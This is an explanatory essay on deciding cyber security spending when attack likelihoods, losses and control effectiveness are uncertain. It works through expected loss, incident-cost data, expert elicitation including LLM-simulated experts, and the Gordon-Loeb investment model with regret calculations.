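# Deciding how much to spend on cyber security when likelihoods, losses and costs are unknown

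## What does a security spending decision need to know?

Organisations spend money on cyber security to make attacks on their computers rarer or less costly. Each year somebody, usually a security manager who answers to a finance director, has to decide how much to spend and what to buy. These purchases earn no income, so their only return is the harm they prevent. To judge whether a purchase is worth its price, the manager needs to estimate the harm the organisation would suffer with it and without it.

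A *control* is any measure that lowers the chance of an attack or the loss it causes. Multi-factor sign-in lowers the chance by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Offline backups, which are copies of data that an intruder on the network cannot reach, reduce the loss from a break-in by getting the firm back to work sooner. A *plan* is a choice of controls, and buying nothing counts as a plan.

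### Expected loss and total cost

The usual measure of harm is *expected loss*, the probability of a harmful event in a year multiplied by its cost. A firm with a one in ten chance each year of a $2 million incident has an expected loss of $200,000 a year. In any given year it loses either nothing or $2 million, and $200,000 is the average over many such years or many such firms.

This arithmetic entered US federal guidance in 1979, when the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* gave agencies a measure called annual loss exposure, the estimated dollar impact of an event times the number of times a year it might happen. The measure never became a formal standard, but Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* recounts that many later designers of risk models treated it as one. The bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),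 and its advice still centres on the same calculation. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to fitting cyber security into an organisation's wider risk management, defines exposure as likelihood times impact. Leaders may want to see the loss per event, which the guide calls single loss expectancy, or the loss per year, which it calls annualized loss expectancy.

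The 1979 version uses the number of events per year, whereas expected loss as defined above uses the probability of an event in a year. The two are nearly equal for rare events. If serious attacks occur independently and average one every ten years, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 9.5%. For weekly events, only the count makes sense.

Expected loss alone cannot rank plans, because controls cost money too. The quantity to compare is the yearly *total cost* of a plan, which is the spending plus the expected loss that remains:

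total cost = spending + (remaining fraction × probability × loss)

The *remaining fraction* is the share of attack success or of loss that remains after a control is in place. A control with a remaining fraction of 0.2 removes four fifths of that success or loss, and buying nothing has a remaining fraction of 1. A control pays for itself when it reduces the expected loss by more than it adds to spending. The National Bureau of Standards already wanted agencies to make this comparison for each safeguard alone, for the whole set, and for what each safeguard added to the rest.

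### Four unknowns

The formula has four inputs, or *parameters*: the likelihood of an attack, the loss it would cause, the cost of the controls, and how well they work. A manager rarely knows any of them exactly.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) splits likelihood into the chance that somebody attempts an attack and the chance that the attempt does harm, both over a stated period, such as the next year. In a worked example from NIST's 2025 guide, analysts estimate a 70% chance that a known criminal or state group will target a health records system and a 30% chance that such an attack would succeed, which makes 21% overall. Internal tests and network scans support the 30%, but the 70% rests on the analysts' understanding of the attackers' habits, which no scan of the firm's own network can check.

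Soon after an incident, a firm pays for investigators, repairs and compensation to customers, and loses hours of service. It can roughly estimate these losses in advance. Fines, cancelled contracts and the loss of customers who no longer trust the firm come later and may be larger. In the health records case, the analysts put the cost at $1.3 million if the attack destroys the data and $2.5 million if it exposes them. Multiplying these figures by the 21% likelihood gives an exposure of $273,000 to $525,000. NIST notes that even the upper figure leaves out lost customers and lawsuits.

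A supplier's quoted price is only part of the cost of a control. It excludes the staff time spent installing and running the control, and the time everyone else loses to, for example, an extra sign-in step. Most controls also work against several threats at once, so the share of the price assigned to any one threat depends partly on how the organisation chooses to divide it.

How well a control works is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. NIST observes in the 2012 guide that early in the life of a system, nobody may know how effective its controls will be. Later, finding out may cost more than the answer is worth. Attackers also respond to defences they notice by waiting, bringing more resources, changing method or picking a softer target, which NIST calls *threat shifting*. A control can therefore be very effective against last year's attack and much less effective against the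 attack that comes after it is installed. For the same reason, the likelihood and the remaining fraction are not independent, although nearly every method treats them as if they were.

A *deterministic assessment* gives each parameter a single number and treats it as true. NIST's 2025 guide gives the example of an invented company whose payroll system is open to password guessing. The company's security leaders, when polled, put the chance of an attack at 50 to 70%, with a mean of 60%. They expect a successful attack to cost between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, most likely $2.0 million. The company enters 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million in its list of risks.

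That entry no longer shows the ranges. NIST suggests that the company could have written "$1.02 million to $1.44 million" instead, and reports that some specialists consider a range more helpful, and likely more accurate, than a single figure. Even this range is too narrow to reflect the opinions behind it, because it varies the loss but keeps the likelihood at 60%. If both vary, the exposure runs from $850,000 to $1.68 million. NIST holds that deterministic models suit cases with sufficient information and that probabilistic methods are better for the rest.

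### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A number can be uncertain because of chance (*aleatory* uncertainty) or lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). If a firm knew that its yearly chance of a serious attack was 0.10, it still could not tell whether an attack would come this year, and no amount of study would help. If the firm does not know whether the yearly chance is 0.05 or 0.30, evidence could narrow the gap. Ten years without an attack would have a probability of about 3 in 100 if the yearly chance were 0.30 and about 60 in 100 if it were 0.05, so such a record would point towards the lower figure. The same record would do little to separate 0.05 from 0.10, and it would be even weaker evidence if the attackers had changed in the meantime.

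Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on who is modelling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. A criminal group's choice of next victim looks random to the firms on its list, but not to the group. Most of what makes cyber risk hard to estimate seems to be epistemic. The 2012 NIST guide lists a future that may not resemble the past, incomplete knowledge of the adversary, undiscovered flaws, and unrecognised dependencies between systems.

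For the last two items on that list, the analyst may be unable to make even an imprecise estimate. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat *ignorance* as a separate category, in which the analyst does not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and so can give neither a probability nor a sensible range.

The economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He reserved the word "risk" for cases in which the spread of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases without such knowledge, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight's distinction is about whether trustworthy probabilities exist, while the aleatory and epistemic labels describe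 where the doubt comes from. In practice the two distinctions overlap a good deal.

Knight cared about the distinction because grouping makes risk more predictable. An insurer with 1,000 client firms, each with a known and independent 0.10 chance of attack in a year, can expect about 100 attacks a year, and seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120. If the chance is the same for every firm but nobody knows whether it is 0.05 or 0.30, the insurer may face around 50 attacks or around 300, and signing up more clients does not remove that uncertainty. Ransomware falls between Knight's two cases. Many firms have suffered it, so a group of instances exists, but their defences differ and the attackers keep adapting. Knight allowed for such cases, and thought that grouping helped with them only within narrow limits.

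He also conceded that his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no practical difference to a single isolated decision, because people turn their opinion into odds and act on the odds. On this view, a manager who believes in a 0.10 chance because of good statistics and one who believes in it on a hunch would buy the same controls. The argument is persuasive for a single purchase that nobody will revisit, but less so for a security budget, which is set every year. The manager with the hunch could gain from better information, and may have good reason to prefer a plan that still works tolerably well if the hunch is wrong.

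The choice of method also depends on this distinction. According to Kutej and Rass, analysts typically represent chance variation with probability distributions and simulation, and lack of knowledge with intervals, scenarios and structured expert judgement. A method made for one kind of uncertainty may handle the other badly. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, under a load that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the chance of collapse is 0.0027. But engineers have estimated those two averages and two spreads from limited data, so the 0.0027 is uncertain too. Li and colleagues warn that blending the two kinds of uncertainty can bias the analysis and mislead its readers.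 Similarly, a yearly attack probability of 0.10 describes chance but doesn't show how confident the firm is in that estimate.

Before choosing a method, a manager has to work out how much the firm knows about each parameter. The firm may have a probability it trusts, a range and some idea of which values in it are more likely, a range alone, or no range that its experts would defend. Each of these supports a different kind of calculation.

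### A running example

Suppose a firm worries about one event, a serious ransomware attack, in which criminals break in, encrypt the firm's files and demand money for the key. The firm can afford only one of two security packages, and it may also buy neither. The sign-in package costs $80,000 a year and lowers the chance of a successful attack through multi-factor sign-in and faster patching (installing fixes for software flaws). The backup package costs $150,000 a year and lowers the loss from a successful attack. Its staff can give a range and a best estimate for everything else.

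| Parameter | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious attack, with no package | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss from an attack, with no package | $500,000 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Share of the attack probability that remains with the sign-in package | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Share of the loss that remains with the backup package | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

To keep the sums short, we assume that the firm suffers at most one serious attack a year, that the two prices are fixed quotes, and that the packages don't help against other threats (in reality, backups also help after a fire or a failed disk). The best estimates for the chance and the loss are well below the middle of their ranges because the staff can imagine a year or an attack much worse than the one they think most plausible. Beyond these best estimates, the staff offer no view on which values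 within a range are more likely.

A deterministic assessment takes the middle column and ignores the other two.

| Plan | Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0.10 × $2 million = $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Sign-in package | $80,000 | 0.50 × 0.10 × $2 million = $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Backup package | $150,000 | 0.10 × 0.50 × $2 million = $100,000 | $250,000 |

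The sign-in package is the best option, $20,000 a year better than doing nothing. The backup package is the worst, because it costs $150,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $100,000.

Both packages leave the same expected loss, so the $70,000 difference between them is entirely in price. But with the sign-in package the firm faces a 5% chance of losing $2 million, and with the backups a 10% chance of losing $1 million. Soo Hoo regards it as the main drawback of expected loss that it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare ruinous ones. A firm that could survive losing $1 million but not $2 million might sensibly pay extra for the backups. The running example ignores this possibility and counts every dollar of loss equally. The sections that follow apply each method to this same firm, with the same three plans and the same ranges.

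## Where do the numbers come from, and how far can they be trusted?

A firm that has never suffered a serious attack cannot work out the cost of one from its own records. Its staff have to use other organisations' data, from incident databases, insurance claims and surveys, or rely on judgement. These data are fairly plentiful for losses, patchy for attack rates and scarce for the effect of controls. Even for losses, one source's estimate of the cost of an incident may be more than a hundred times another's.

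### Losses

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, is one of the largest recent analyses of cyber incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsored the study, which uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, drawn from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a known loss, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million. One in twenty cost more than $32 million.

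The mean is 23 times the median because the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most incidents cost comparatively little and a few cost so much that they account for most of the average. Expected loss requires the mean because the median does not reflect how large the worst losses are. The choice can decide a purchase. If the example firm keeps its 0.10 chance of attack but uses the median, its expected loss is about $60,000 a year, and the $80,000 sign-in package saves $30,000. With the mean, the package saves $700,000.

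Neither figure suits a firm of ordinary size, because the largest companies suffer the largest losses.

| Victim's yearly revenue | Median loss | Loss that 5% of incidents exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

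At firms with less than $1 billion in revenue, more than 95% of incidents cost less than the overall mean of $14 million. If the example firm belongs in the first row, the $500,000 at the bottom of its loss range is defensible. Most incidents cost less than that, but the firm is asking only about serious attacks. Such an attack could also cost more than the $6 million at the top of the range.

Insurance claims are skewed in the same way. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), from a company that works with cyber insurers, covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), the claims ranged from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million, and eight exceeded $100 million. Those eight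 add at least $130,000 to the average of the 9,171 claims in the financial analysis, so a sample that missed them would have a much lower mean.

Surveys give far smaller figures. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. Among medium and large businesses, the median was £30. Only 19% of businesses that had a breach or attack reported any bad outcome. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, the average cost to businesses of their most disruptive breach or attack was £3,550, even after the analysts dropped every answer of £0.

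The survey covers any breach or attack that the organisation noticed, including those that did no harm, whereas the databases include only incidents that become public. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarising the 2025/2026 survey, notes that only 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation. Costlier breaches are probably more likely to become public, in which case the databases overstate the cost of a typical incident and understate how often incidents happen.

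Both kinds of source also miss part of the loss. The Cyentia Institute counts mainly direct costs that show up in public records. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* cautions that the survey collects perceived costs rather than audited ones, and that organisations can only report the breaches they know about.

IBM's figure is probably the one managers see most often. Baker Donelson's *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives it as a global average of $4.44 million per data breach. IBM sells security products and gains from alarming numbers, but this one is not obviously inflated, since it is less than a third of the Cyentia Institute's mean. It is also about seven times Cyentia's median, so it would be a mistake to read it as the cost of a typical breach.

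Losses also change quickly. On the Cyentia Institute's trend lines, the median ransomware loss rose from about $156,000 in 2008 to $3.2 million in 2024, while the median loss in retail fell from $6.5 million to $142,000. Criminals then turned to retailers. Resilience's *2025 Cyber Risk Report* describes how retail went from almost no material losses among the insurer's clients in 2024 to one of its three costliest industries a year later, with an average loss of $2.6 million. Those clients are a small sample, and the insurer has an interest in the findings, but a retailer that had extrapolated the falling trend would have badly underestimated its possible losses.

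### Attack rates

The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one publicly known incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. Among the eight industries it charts, the latest figure ranges from 4.1% in entertainment to 11.2% in manufacturing. The 9.3% covers incidents of every type, so the example firm's best estimate of 0.10 for ransomware alone is fairly pessimistic, unless a great many attacks stay secret.

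These rates depend on how often people report attacks as well as how often attacks happen. The institute attributes part of the early rise to new laws that made firms disclose breaches. Reports also arrive late. The database showed a sharp drop in incidents in the last quarter of 2024, but when the institute checked it against Feedly, a service that tracks attacks as news of them appears, it found more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter and no drop.

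In autumn 2026 attack rates changed too quickly for yearly figures to capture. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the number of reports it had received from businesses. The figures are in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) (recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access).

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
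| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and about nine times the spring's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites a Kyodo News count of 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

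A ninefold rise in reports need not mean a ninefold rise in break-ins. The commission notes that its counts are preliminary, and that when a business has passed its data to a contractor, both may report the same incident. One breach at a contractor with fifty clients could therefore produce fifty-one reports. This double counting may be substantial, judging by the title of a Nippon.com article of 6 December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). But the counts leave out most financial and telecoms firms, which report to other authorities.

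Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a similar change on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned that an unprecedented rise was still to come, and experts had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing, but even a national agency seems to have learned of the change some weeks after it began.

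The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting the same weaknesses as before, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. If so, the likelihood of attack has risen, while the remaining fraction of ordinary controls may have changed little. A threefold rise would move the example firm from its best estimate of 0.10 to its upper limit of 0.30. An estimate made in the spring could have been out of date before the budget took effect.

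### What controls cost and how well they work

*Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) calls the harm that a control does to normal work its indirect cost. This cost can also have a heavy tail, which no supplier's quote includes. In 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's protective software crashed about 8.5 million computers (Dekker, 2025, *Uncertainty in Security*).

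To show why effectiveness is hard to measure, Zhang and Malacaria ask how anyone could rate a firewall, a filter on network traffic, that no intruder has ever breached. It may be excellent, or no capable attacker may have tried to breach it. To judge which is more likely, the firm needs to know how many serious attempts the firewall has faced. Suppose it stops either 99% of serious attempts or only 50%. If it has faced ten, the good firewall had a 90% chance of stopping them all and the poor one about 0.1%, so a clean record is strong evidence that the firewall is good. If it has faced none, a clean record was certain either way and is no evidence at all. Firms know roughly how many breaches they have discovered, but they rarely know how many serious attempts they have faced.

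A laboratory test supplies the attempted attacks, but its results may not carry over to a working network. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) reviews 151 works and finds that careful comparisons of intrusion detectors (software that flags suspicious activity) contradict one another. One ranks a method called random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two types of neural network. Two others each put a different type of neural network first. Le attributes the contradictions to differences in test design, which he or she says can shift the scores by more than the gaps between the methods. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the product will work in a particular firm.

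Records of real incidents at least show how the attackers got in. In the Cyentia Institute's data, stolen or misused sign-in details played a part in 43% to 60% of incidents with a known method over the past decade. If multi-factor sign-in stopped all of these and no attacker switched to another method, 40% to 57% of incidents would remain, which fits the example firm's best estimate of 0.50 for its sign-in package. But attackers do switch methods, and over the same period attacks through flaws in public-facing applications rose from below 10% to a peak of 38%.

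Insurers can see both a client's controls and its claims, so they are well placed to measure the effect directly, but they also have a commercial interest because they sell cover. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) says that detection and response (the tools and staff that spot an intruder and shut them out) could cut the cost of a claim a thousandfold. Taken literally, this is a remaining fraction of 0.001. The figure describes a favourable case, probably an intrusion caught in the first hours, and should not be used as an average when setting a budget.

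Allianz also cites German industry figures in which the losses of insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic damage from cyber crime rose by 250%. It attributes the smaller rise to its clients' precautions, many of which are a condition of cover, and to insurers' advice and help.

Such comparisons can mislead because firms with good controls tend to be well run in other ways. They patch promptly, train their staff and know what equipment they own. Suppose half of all firms are well run and have a yearly breach rate of 4%, while the other half have a rate of 12%. A certain control has no effect, but 80% of the well-run firms have bought it and only 20% of the others. The firms with the control will then have a breach rate of 5.6%, and the firms without it 10.4%. An analyst with the claims data would wrongly conclude that the control nearly halves the number of breaches.

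Adjusting statistically for the firm's size and industry would not remove this error, because good management is hard to observe. The cleanest remedy is to assign the control at random to some offices or staff and compare them with the rest. Le lists randomised field trials among the methods researchers can use, but firms guard their security data closely. One early study in Le's review mainly reported a failed attempt to test its ideas on real firms.

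### Expert estimates

When firms lack records, they turn to experts. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, ran a detailed exercise of this kind to estimate how much AI tools add to the yearly damage from cyber attacks (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). The researchers looked at losses worldwide rather than at one firm, but they had to fill the same gaps in the records.

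They built nine attack models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving through the network. Each step's probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. The researchers used incident data and case studies to set a baseline for attackers without AI, and a security expert checked each model. They then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the system could solve on one of two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. No data connect these test results to the success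 of real attacks, so the researchers needed expert judgement.

For one of the nine models, ransomware against smaller firms, the researchers ran a two-round *Delphi exercise*, in which experts estimate separately, learn of one another's reasoning, and then estimate again. The experts are usually anonymous, so that nobody defers to seniority. This exercise included an online workshop between the rounds. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 judgements, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For each judgement, the expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two ends.

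The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Only the disagreement about quantities grew with the AI ability in question. Part of the reason is that probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 1. The disagreement still matters because three of the model's four factors are quantities, and the model multiplies them. Two experts who differ by a factor of three on each quantity could differ by a factor of 27 on the total.

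Because the exercise takes weeks or months of experts' time, the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, five professional personas and asked each for estimates. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large.

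The simulated experts also agreed more closely than the people did, and were less uncertain. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too alike to offer diverse opinions. As the questions moved on to AI abilities that nobody had yet seen, the people allowed for increasingly extreme outcomes, but the simulated experts did not.

This narrowness helps explain an odd result. The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models but lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. But they had also replaced the baseline's long upper tail with a narrower, more symmetrical range, which pulled down the mean. A manager who trims the top end of a loss range because it looks implausible makes the same error.

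Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and those numbers are now dated. The NCSC wrote on 1 December 2026 that the progress of frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

Experts can agree and still be wrong. An expert is *well calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the true value. Nobody can check this for attacks with AI systems that do not yet exist, so the researchers instead tested whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. Someone aware of being an outlier arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their confidence sensibly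 and others hardly at all. Some experts also made more obvious mistakes. One seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated security experts are, but a firm can test its own staff. It can ask them for 90% ranges on things it will soon be able to count, such as how many employees will click the link in next month's test phishing email. If only 12 of 20 ranges contain the answer, the staff are overconfident, and a range like the example firm's 0.05 to 0.30 is probably too narrow as well. This test is only a rough guide, because people who judge frequent events well may still judge rare ones badly.

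### The dispute over quantification

In an inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Dekker argues that risk estimates are too imprecise to support good security decisions. To estimate probability and impact, firms need to know how vulnerable their software is, how much each control helps, how often incidents happen and what they cost, and they mostly lack this information. This is uncertainty in Knight's sense, and Dekker concludes that risk calculation is a rough approximation that can work over short periods and in small, isolated systems, but not in general.

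Dekker also cites the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, because an attack nobody has thought of may always remain. Dekker argues that, as a result, nobody can refute the claim that removing a control would make a firm less secure. This makes it easy to justify adding controls and hard to justify removing them, so firms accumulate overlapping measures of doubtful value. These measures add complexity and sometimes fail, as CrowdStrike's software did.

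The difficulty of removing controls seems to me to be a poor argument against numbers.

A finance director can examine and reject the claim that a security measure is worth $80,000 a year, whereas nobody can disprove a charge that a firm is "less secure". Herley's point also concerns security as an absolute. With enough cases, a firm can test a relative claim, such as whether an extra sign-in step halves the number of stolen accounts.

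Dekker's complaint about precision is harder to answer. In the running example, the deterministic assessment puts the sign-in package $20,000 a year ahead of buying nothing. That margin is too small to justify much confidence, because it rests on a loss estimate whose high end is twelve times its low end.

Murray and colleagues defend quantification on different grounds. Published numbers, they argue, let experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which labels such as "high" and "medium" do not allow. Their own exercise partly supports this. The nine experts roughly agreed on whether an attack would succeed but differed widely on how many attacks there would be and what they would cost, so better data on those quantities would help most. The researchers also point to nuclear power and aviation, which took decades to develop rigorous quantitative methods.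 That comparison is a little optimistic, because attackers, unlike mechanical parts, can change their behaviour when defenders learn how they operate.

The manager has to set this year's budget even if the disagreement remains unsettled. Any budget, even zero, implies some view of the likelihood and the loss, so the manager cannot avoid estimating them. Errors in these estimates matter to the decision only if they are large enough to change which plan is best. Zhang and Malacaria accept that security measurements are intrinsically imprecise, and look for plans that still work well when the measurements are wrong.

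## How does a single-number assessment set a budget, and what does a wrong number cost?

The example firm can choose only between two packages at fixed prices. A firm that can spend any amount must also decide where to stop, since the first dollars usually buy more protection than later ones. The best-known method for finding that point is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The method is deterministic and gives a single budget. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022) that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model as a guide for small firms.

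### The Gordon-Loeb model

Like NIST, Gordon and Loeb separate the chance that somebody attempts an attack from the chance that the attempt succeeds, which they call the *vulnerability*, v. They assume that the firm cannot influence the chance of an attempt, so they multiply it by the cost of a breach and call the product the potential loss, L. The expected loss is then vL. In NIST's health records example, with the higher cost figure, L is $1.75 million and v is 0.30.

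The firm then spends an extra amount z on security. The *breach function*, S(z, v), is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending, so S divided by v is the fraction of the original probability that remains. Gordon and Loeb assume first that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, so S(z, 0) = 0. Second, if the firm spends nothing extra, the probability stays at v, so S(0, v) = v. Third, each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, and a large enough budget can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes without ever reaching it.

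The net benefit of the spending is the expected loss it prevents, minus the spending itself:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

The budget with the highest net benefit is also the one with the lowest total cost, because the two always add up to vL. To find it, Gordon and Loeb set the slope of the net benefit to zero, which gives the *first-order condition*:

−S_z(z, v) × L = 1

Here S_z is the change in breach probability per extra dollar. The condition means the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than that, the best budget is zero.

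To get further, Gordon and Loeb needed particular breach functions, and they chose two families:

S = v / (1 + az)^b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 1

S = v^(1 + az), with a > 0

The numbers a and b describe how productive the spending is. In the first family, a given budget removes the same share of the breach probability however vulnerable the system is. In the second, it removes a smaller share when the system is more vulnerable. A budget that makes az equal to 1 squares the probability, which reduces 0.1 to 0.01 but 0.9 only to 0.81. As a result, some very vulnerable systems are not worth protecting. With a = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, spending pays only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

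For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, so the firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Their model covers a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets spending respond as attacks arrive in bursts.

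### A worked budget

Suppose a larger firm than the one in the running example has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Its breach function is the simplest in the first family, S = v/(1 + az), and $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability, so a = 0.00001. The total cost in dollars is

z + 1,000,000 / (1 + z/100,000)

The first $100,000 of spending reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $500,000. The second reduces it to $333,000, a gain of $167,000, which still exceeds the $100,000 spent. The third reduces it to $250,000, a gain of $83,000, which is less than the amount spent, so the firm should stop somewhere between $200,000 and $300,000.

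The first-order condition, (1 + az)² = a × vL = 10, gives the exact budget. Solving it makes 1 + az about 3.16 and z about $216,000, which is 21.6% of the original expected loss. The remaining expected loss is $316,000 and the total cost is $532,000, a little over half the cost of doing nothing. For this breach function, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the original expected loss, and it reaches 25% only when a × vL equals 4.

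### What a wrong estimate of the loss costs

If the firm spends its $216,000 but the true expected loss is not $1 million, the error costs it the difference between what this plan costs and what the best plan for the true loss would have cost. Decision theorists call this difference *regret*, and some use it to choose plans.

| True expected loss | Best spending | Total cost of best plan | Total cost of $216,000 plan | Cost of the error |
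|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $58,000 | $216,000 | $295,000 | $79,000 (37%) |
| $500,000 | $124,000 | $347,000 | $374,000 | $27,000 (8%) |
| $1 million | $216,000 | $532,000 | $532,000 | $0 |
| $2 million | $347,000 | $794,000 | $849,000 | $54,000 (7%) |
| $4 million | $532,000 | $1,165,000 | $1,481,000 | $316,000 (27%) |

Small errors in the estimated loss cost little. If the true loss is 20% higher than the estimate, the firm pays only about $3,000 a year more than it would with the best budget, because near that budget an extra dollar of spending prevents almost exactly a dollar of loss. The cost grows quickly as the error gets larger. For this breach function, if the true loss is k times the estimate, the error costs (√k − 1)² × $316,000. An error by a factor of two in either direction costs less than 10% of the best plan's total, and an error by a factor of four costs about a third.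 Published estimates of incident costs differ by far more than a factor of four.

In dollars, a fourfold underestimate costs four times as much as a fourfold overestimate, $316,000 against $79,000. But the overestimate is worse as a percentage of the best plan's cost, 37% against 27%, because the best plan costs less when the loss is small. (This 37% is unrelated to Gordon and Loeb's.) The dollar figures seem the better guide for a firm that counts every dollar equally. If its manager thinks the two errors are equally likely, the firm should budget somewhat more than $216,000.

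In the running example, the firm chooses from a fixed menu, so an error in its estimate costs nothing unless it changes the choice. If both packages halve the expected loss, the sign-in package always beats the backups, and it beats buying nothing whenever the expected loss exceeds $160,000. At the firm's estimate of $200,000, the sign-in package is already the best choice, so an underestimate of any size does no harm. An overestimate does harm if the true expected loss is below $160,000. For example, if the chance and the loss are both at the bottom of their ranges, the expected loss is $25,000 and the package leaves the firm $67,500 worse off than if it had bought nothing.

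### Which estimate matters most

Errors about how well the controls work cost much less in this model. If the expected loss is still $1 million but halving the breach probability really takes $400,000, four times what the firm believed, the best budget is $232,000. The firm's $216,000 plan then costs only about $400 a year more than the best plan. If halving the probability takes just $25,000, the best budget is $133,000 and the firm's plan costs $29,000 a year more than the best plan, or 10%.

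The best budget changes so little because two effects offset each other. When controls work badly, each dollar buys less protection, which is a reason to spend less, but more of the loss remains to be prevented, which is a reason to spend more. But if the controls do nothing at all, the firm wastes the whole $216,000. A manager choosing between two products also still needs to know which works better, even if the total budget hardly depends on it.

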